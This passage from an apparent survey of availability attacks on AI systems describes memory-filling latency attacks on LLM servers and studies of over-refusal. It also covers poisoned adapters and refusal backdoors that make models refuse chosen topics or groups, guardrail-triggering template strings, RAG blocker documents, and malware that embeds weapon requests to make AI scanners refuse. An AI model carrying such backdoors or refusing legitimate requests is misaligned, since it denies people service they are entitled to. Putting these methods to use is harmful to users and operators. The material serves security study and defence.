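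Modern servers use continuous batching, which means they produce one token for each active request in turn and fill any free slot at once from the queue. On a server with 16 slots, the long request takes one, and all ten ordinary requests can start immediately in the others. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, showed that the average extra wait for a first token is then at most

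$$\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

where $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server takes to read the attacker's prompt and $B$ is the number of slots. If reading takes 0.8 seconds, the extra wait on this server is at most 0.05 seconds, however long the output. In one test, 50–75% of all requests came from an attacker who prolonged outputs, yet other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for a first token.

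The bound assumes that the server has spare capacity and free memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token of an active request, so a long request takes up more memory as it runs. Suppose the memory has 1,000 blocks and the long request has filled 950 of them, with 60 seconds left to run. The first ordinary request in the queue needs 60 blocks and the other nine need 5 each. All nine would fit in the 50 free blocks, but a server that admits requests strictly in order makes them wait behind the first.

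| Server | Average wait without the long request | Average wait with it |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 9 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 16 slots, enough memory | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 16 slots, memory nearly full, strict order | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |

Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack exploits this weakness. The attacker first fills the memory with requests that have long outputs, then sends smaller ones to keep it full. This forces the server to repeatedly suspend requests and later restore or redo their work. The attacker can't see the memory but can estimate how full it is from the pace of the server's replies.

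The next table gives the average time, in seconds, that other users waited for a first token when vLLM, a widely used serving program, ran in its default configuration. LoopLLM, which prolongs outputs, and ExtendAttack, which prolongs reasoning, are existing attacks. Wang and colleagues sent them at fixed intervals without regard to the server's memory.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
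|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

In Wang and colleagues' own table, two existing attacks on output length, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, made users wait several times longer than normal, which doesn't quite fit their description of such attacks as largely ineffective. The waits were probably this long because the attacks sometimes filled the memory by accident. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone did more harm than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. Delays also varied more than the averages show. Under Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts, one in a hundred requests to Qwen3-8B waited about 400 seconds or more.

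Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar at the prices Wang and colleagues assumed. The attack cost about 40% less when normal traffic was heavy, because other users had already filled part of the memory. But the experiments used small models, and the attack depends on a server that admits requests in strict order and sets no memory limit per customer. Spreading a model across eight GPUs gave the server enough memory to neutralise the attack.

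### Late answers and wrong answers

A definition of availability based on classification errors doesn't cover most of this harm. The 2010 cost function doesn't include time, so the cost is the same whether an answer takes a millisecond or a minute. The spiking networks gave the same answers as before but used more energy, so their availability was unaffected under the 2006 definition, which requires many errors.

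Defining availability as access to a service works better, and a slow server counts as an availability failure under both the 2010 definition and NIST's. Shumailov and colleagues, like NIST, define availability as timely and reliable access. They present sponge inputs as an attack on availability, which they describe as the part of the security triad that earlier work on machine learning had neglected.

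Time could also enter the cost function. If an answer is due at time $d$ and arrives at time $t$, Gu and colleagues measure its lateness as

$$\max(0,\; t - d)$$

With a limit of 30 milliseconds, the gentler version of Groundswell makes no results late, although the detector takes over 50% longer. The aggressive version makes each result 11.4 milliseconds late. Whether a car can cope with that depends on its speed and on what it does while it waits.

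A delay can also cause a classification error. The system's fallback rule determines which kind, so the same sponge inputs could serve an integrity attack on one system and an availability attack on another. Suppose a spam filter has ten seconds to check each message. If it delivers messages it hasn't checked in time, an attacker can overload it to get spam through, which is an integrity attack. If it holds them back, legitimate mail doesn't arrive, which is an availability attack.

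The answers are not always correct. A translation of 50 characters that runs to thousands can't be a good one, and the aggressive version of Groundswell lost most of the objects in the picture. When the attacker sends the slow request, however, nobody else needs its answer. The attack harms the other users, who may get good answers too late.

Defenses can introduce errors that the attack itself does not cause. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring, before deployment, how much computation ordinary inputs take, then stopping any input that exceeds a threshold and returning an error message. This limits the damage but also produces false positives, because it rejects legitimate inputs that happen to need a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues see a similar problem with servers that share capacity equally among customers, which could leave too little for legitimate users with long documents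 to process.

### Who pays and who waits

Wang and colleagues distinguish slowdowns that mostly affect the attacker's own requests from those that spread to other users. Financial cost is a separate issue, because an attack can cost someone money without causing delays.

A company that offers a free chatbot might pay a supplier \$1.50 per million output tokens, the price that Wang and colleagues assumed. An ordinary answer of 300 tokens would then cost the company \$0.00045, and an answer of 30,000 tokens would cost \$0.045. If an attacker asks 10,000 questions that each produce the longer answer, the company pays \$450 instead of \$4.50. Its other customers may notice nothing, as long as the supplier's servers have enough memory.

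Who bears this cost depends on the contract. An attacker who pays per token bears it, and the supplier earns money from the attack. A supplier that charges per request or a flat monthly fee absorbs the extra cost. With OverThink, whoever runs the model that reads the planted document pays. On a phone or a sensor, the attack drains the battery, which makes the link to availability clearer, because a flat battery stops the device.

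An attack that only raises the company's bill doesn't fit any of the three goals in the 2011 scheme, because nobody has got past a filter, lost access to a service or learned a secret. It becomes an availability attack only if the company reaches its spending limit or withdraws the chatbot. Much of this literature calls every such attack "denial of service", though that is only a possible consequence.

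"Targeted" also means different things for delay and for cost. The Berkeley papers define a target as an input that the classifier gets wrong, but a sponge input harms people who sent other inputs. An attacker who fills a server's memory can choose which service to attack but has little control over which users wait, so the attack is targeted at the service but indiscriminate among its users. To single out one customer of a large provider, the attacker would have to find the server that handles that customer's requests.

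Running up a particular company's bill is easier, since the attacker only has to use the company's own chatbot. That attack targets whoever pays, although any expensive question will do. An attacker who plants a document on a public website for any model to read doesn't choose who pays. The fixed disturbance that Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested is aimed at one device but increases the computation needed for every input the device receives. Sponge poisoning has the same effect for everyone who runs the poisoned model. Gu and colleagues describe a version for object detectors that slows the model only when a trigger is in view.

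## Attacks that make a model refuse legitimate requests

A refusal takes a chatbot very little computing time, unlike an output that never stops, but the user still gets nothing useful. Many developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful material and also add a guardrail, a separate model that checks each request and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. If either rejects a harmless request, that is a false positive, like a real email in the spam folder.

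The comparison with spam filters has limits. Someone whose filter blocks an email may never learn that the email existed, but a chatbot's user sees the refusal and can reword the request. Errors are also harder to define for a chatbot, since people disagree more about which questions it should answer than about which emails are spam.

### Refusals without an attacker

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and measure it as

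$$\Pr[\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request}]$$

which is the false positive rate under another name. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, plot it against the share of malicious prompts that a model refuses. One existing defense cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama3-8B-Instruct to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless prompts. A developer who tested only for jailbreaks would have been pleased with it.

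These refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A typical example would be a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A high refusal rate on one of these benchmarks doesn't mean that the model refuses everyday requests as often.

It also isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) sorts replies into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model does what the user asked but adds objections or a disclaimer. The measured error rate depends on how researchers count partial refusals, just as SpamBayes's error rate depends on how they count messages labeled "unsure".

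Over-refusal seems to be a side effect of ordinary safety training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones using a language model's internal representations. The classifiers did this well, but when tested on harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse, they classified most of them as malicious. Training a model to refuse malicious prompts therefore tends to make it refuse these too. The experiment can't show whether the model confuses the meaning of the prompts or only reacts to alarming words. The harmless training examples excluded anything that provoked a refusal, so alarming words alone may have been enough to separate the two groups.

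Defenses against poisoning can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Lee and colleagues note that several of them penalise a model throughout fine-tuning for any drift from safe behaviour, which often increases such refusals. Their own defense adds a penalty only if the next training step would weaken safe behaviour or make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

A refusal caused by an attack looks the same to the user as one caused by clumsy safety training. To tell them apart, researchers compare the system's replies to the same harmless requests with and without the attack, and count only the requests that it answered without the attack.

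### Poisoned alignment data

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions on chosen topics or from chosen groups of users. The attack uses adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a large model to customise it without retraining all of it. Developers often download adapters from public sites, so the attacker trains one on poisoned data and uploads it. Any application built with that adapter then refuses the same questions from its own users.

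The training set had 10,000 examples. In the main experiment, 8,500 were ordinary instructions with helpful answers, 300 were harmful requests with refusals, as in normal safety training, and 1,200 were the attacker's. The attacker's examples paired harmless questions about the target with polite refusals. For some targets, they also included the same questions about a different group, with helpful answers. From these pairs, the model learns to refuse based on the group named rather than the question asked.

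The four targets were two topics (men and the US Democratic Party) and two groups of users (gamers and lawyers), whom the model had to recognise from the kind of question they asked. With 12% of the data poisoned, four models refused 87.75% to 90.5% of targeted questions on average, but only about 2% of questions on other topics. Scores for helpfulness and for safety on harmful prompts stayed close to those of unpoisoned models.

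The attack needs less data if its target is narrower. The table gives the results for smaller shares of poisoned data.

| Target | Poisoned share | Refused | Refused for comparison groups or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four targets (Llama2-7B) | 2% | 68% | About 2% |
| The Democratic Party, on health policy only (Llama2-7B) | 0.2% | 73% | About 2% |
| South Asian patients of a medical chatbot | 1% | 23% | Close to 0% |
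| One ethnic group, in nine other chat applications | 1% | Up to 40% | Under 10% |
| Stanford graduates in a CV screening system | 1% | 27% of CVs rejected | 2% |

The 0.2% in the second row is only 20 examples. But in the paper's main scenario, the attacker assembles the whole training set and publishes the finished adapter, so the poisoned share is hardly a constraint. The share matters more when an attacker has to slip examples into someone else's data.

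Further training by the developer reduced the refusals but didn't eliminate them. After 150 passes through 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, Llama2-7B still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% of questions about men, and about a fifth of questions from gamers and lawyers.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. When one client out of ten poisoned its data, the shared model refused 58.75% of questions on the targets. This rose to 66.25% when the client also changed its training objective to give refusals more weight. With two malicious clients, the model refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party, or 98% with the changed objective. None of four defenses lowered either figure by more than four points. The two-client attack was less precise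 when the clients only poisoned their data, because the model also refused 13% of questions on other topics.

Other defenses did no better. A program that inspects adapters for signs of poisoning missed all ten poisoned adapters it was tested on, even though the researchers had added similar ones to its training data. Discarding the half of the training data that the model fit worst removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random. Two detectors that monitor a model's internal activity caught nearly all conventional backdoors but scored between 5% and 13% on the induced refusals. The paper calls these scores accuracy, but they are probably the share of refused questions that the detectors flagged, since random guessing would be about 50% accurate on a balanced test.

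One explanation is that a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker has to change little. Suppose the model refuses a certain question with probability $p$ and the attacker wants to raise this to $\alpha$. The smallest change that achieves this, measured as the divergence between the new and old distributions of answers, is

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

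The same formula applies to any other kind of answer the attacker wants. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it gives about 3.8 for an answer that already has a 1% chance and about 8.0 for one with a 0.01% chance. The figure is higher if the attacker wants specific new wording, whereas an attacker who wants a refusal can accept any polite one. When Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same 100 prompts either to refuse or to give unfamiliar answers, refusal required smaller changes to the weights. This reasoning holds only if refusal is the likelier response before the attack, which is plausible for a safety-trained model but not guaranteed for every question.

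### Text in a prompt template

An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who can edit a prompt template, the standing text that a program on the user's computer adds to each request. The attacker might get access through a software vulnerability or persuade the user to download a tampered template. The inserted text causes the guardrail on the server to block that user's harmless requests, while other users of the service notice nothing.

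If $m$ is a harmless request, $t$ the template and $g(t)$ the altered template, the attacker wants a guardrail $f$ for which

$$f(m \oplus t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(m \oplus g(t)) = 1$$

for every $m$, where $\oplus$ joins two texts and 1 means "unsafe". An openly harmful sentence in the template would often be enough, but anyone who read the template would see it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao therefore started from such a sentence and had a program repeatedly replace or delete parts of it. The program favoured versions that still triggered the guardrail but were shorter and less similar in meaning to the original. The results were strings of about 30 to 40 characters with no clear meaning.

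The table shows how often the model refused harmless requests when text found by this search was added. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can use its weights to guide the search, while an attacker without that knowledge sees only its replies.

| Guardrail or model | Attacker's knowledge | Text at the end of the request | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 83.5% |
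| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the two earlier versions, perhaps because its developers had focused on harmful requests that got through. Banning a list of toxic words from the inserted text made little difference for Llama Guard 3. The attack still worked 97.6% of the time, with slightly longer text. It worked best on short requests, presumably because the inserted text then makes up more of what the guardrail reads.

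GPT-4o was much harder to attack. Text that worked on Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to refuse only 0.7% of requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that models with stronger reasoning are less affected by meaningless text, but they didn't test this separately.

Two defenses designed against jailbreaks reduced the attack's success rate, but not below 40%. Both also made the guardrail unreliable in normal use, where it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

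### Documents that block an answer

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If some of those documents come from the public, an attacker can add one. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single "blocker" document can stop such a system from answering a particular question. The attacker might be a business owner who doesn't want an assistant to summarise bad reviews. The attack affects everyone who asks the question, including people the attacker doesn't know.

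A blocker has two parts. The first repeats the question so that the system ranks the document as highly relevant, which worked more than 97% of the time. The second is a string of 50 tokens that the attacker improves by trial and error. At each step, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each one, and keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The attacker needs to know the exact question, but not which language model the system uses.

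On six small and medium-sized open models, blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the model and the type of refusal the attacker sought. The model read each blocker alongside four genuine documents. The system never retrieved a blocker for any other question, so the attack had no measured effect on the rest of the service.

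Blockers made for one of these models rarely worked on another, with success rates of at most 19%. Shafran and colleagues also built blockers directly against three commercial models. These worked for three of ten questions on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and for one of ten on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to say much about how vulnerable large models are.

Only some of these failures are false positives in the strict sense. The attacker could aim for a refusal based on safety, accuracy or insufficient information. In every case, the search stopped as soon as the reply contained "I don't know", which the system's instructions told the model to say if it couldn't answer. The success rates therefore include every kind of failure to answer. Safety training still seems to contribute to the attack's success, because models that scored higher on an existing safety benchmark were more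 vulnerable to blockers.

### Triggers for refusal

Zhang, Xiong and Mao also planted a backdoor that makes a model refuse legitimate requests. The attacker needs access to both the fine-tuning data and a user's template, but the text in the template can be an ordinary polite sentence, which is less suspicious than a meaningless string. Once the model is in use, the attacker can also choose which users it refuses.

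They compared this with fine-tuning a model to refuse everything, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Ten poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests. A second attack used a trigger and 20 examples, some of which showed normal answers to requests without the trigger, and made GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8%. GPT-4o refused 2.3% after the first attack and 12.5% after the second. The trigger probably helps by giving the model a clear signal to learn, but the two attacks also used different amounts of data.

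A topic can also be a trigger, like the ordinary text that triggered the backdoored agents. When the topic is the Democratic Party, anyone who asks about it includes the trigger in their own request. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to users' requests, but can't control when the model refuses.

### Refusals that hide malware

In 2026, security companies found malware that seemed designed to make language models refuse to analyze it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that delivers further malware, and it contains a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment has no effect when the script runs, but a language model scanning the file may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. ESET did not report whether this worked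 on any scanner. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) adds that the group has passed targets to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET cites a similar case in Python packages, where material likely to trigger safety policies came before the malicious code. The security company Socket counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages in that campaign, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*.

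*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report for Cisco's security research group, gives the best available figure on effectiveness. It covers 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain text aimed at AI tools. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. These techniques include false statements that a file is harmless as well as refusal tricks, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a refusal trick would succeed. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it.

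A request to analyse malware is legitimate, so the refusal is a false positive of the model's safety training. If the scanner then lets the file through, as an overloaded spam filter might, the defender also has a false negative, which the Berkeley scheme classes as an integrity attack. Zscaler, another security company, advises that a scanner should escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. This prevents the false negative, but an attacker could then send many files that provoke refusals and keep the human analysts busy. ESET likewise warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents toward actions that need human review.

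### Refusing everything or refusing one topic

A template that blocks 97% of a user's requests resembles the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, and a model that refuses one topic resembles the focused attack. The broad attack is again easier to notice, because a user whose requests nearly all fail will soon look for a cause. Zhang, Xiong and Mao recommend checking the whole system by hand when this happens. The attacker can try to hide only the inserted text, because the user will always see the refusals.

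Suppose 1% of the questions users ask a chatbot concern the attacker's topic, and an attack raises the refusal rate on those questions from 2% to 90% but leaves it at 2% on the rest. The overall refusal rate rises from 2% to just under 2.9%. A benchmark for over-refusal would not detect the change if it contained no questions on the topic.

People whose requests are refused often can't tell that the model answered someone else. A South Asian patient who gets no advice from a medical chatbot may assume that it refuses such questions from everybody. Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals also raise less suspicion than wrong answers, because language models often refuse and nobody can check a refusal against the facts.

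Asking each question twice, changing only the patient's ethnicity or the name of the party, and comparing the refusal rates would reveal the difference. Al Mamun and colleagues measured their attack this way with 100 questions. The tester still has to think of the right group or topic, just as a defender of SpamBayes would have had to guess which email the attacker wanted to block. The detectors that monitor internal activity may have failed for a similar reason, since their training included refusals of questions about men but the test used questions about the Democratic Party.

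### Denial of service, bias or loss of integrity

Zhang, Xiong and Mao call induced refusal denial of service, and so do Shafran and colleagues. Al Mamun and colleagues call it censorship or bias. Their measure of bias is the difference in the share of requests that the model answers:

$$\Delta DP = \Pr[\text{answer} \mid \text{other groups}] - \Pr[\text{answer} \mid \text{target group}]$$

$\Delta DP$ can vary independently of availability. A chatbot that refuses 90% of harmless questions from every group is nearly useless, but its $\Delta DP$ is zero. The poisoned medical chatbot still answered 77% of questions from South Asian patients, so it was usable most of the time, but its $\Delta DP$ of 23 points exceeds the 20 that Al Mamun and colleagues treat as a high degree of bias.

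"Censorship" is a better term when the attack targets a topic. The model refuses every user who asks about the Democratic Party, for example, which harms the party and public debate as well as those users.

Definitions of integrity attacks cover many of the same cases as definitions of availability attacks. Selective refusal is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 Berkeley scheme, but it also meets Papernot and colleagues' definition of an integrity attack. NIST's criterion for poisoned predictive systems also suggests classifying it as an integrity attack, because the refusals affect only a narrow set of inputs.

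The CV screening system is the strongest case for calling the harm a loss of integrity. The poisoned model refused to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. The next step gave the refusal a low score because it contained no qualifications, and the system rejected the candidates. The recruiter using the system still got a decision on every applicant and had no obvious reason to think anything was missing. The rejections were wrong and harmed people who had never used the model.

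Unequal refusals can also arise without an attacker. Khorramrouz and Levy gave three models 32,800 harmful prompts, made by inserting the names of 41 groups into 800 templates, such as requests for insulting stereotypes. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim people than when it was French people or Taoists. The models should refuse all such prompts, so the errors here are false negatives, and the groups with low refusal rates get less protection rather than less service. Unequal refusal rates therefore don't prove that someone has poisoned the model. An auditor checking a downloaded adapter could ask the base model the same harmless questions without the adapter and see whether the difference remains.
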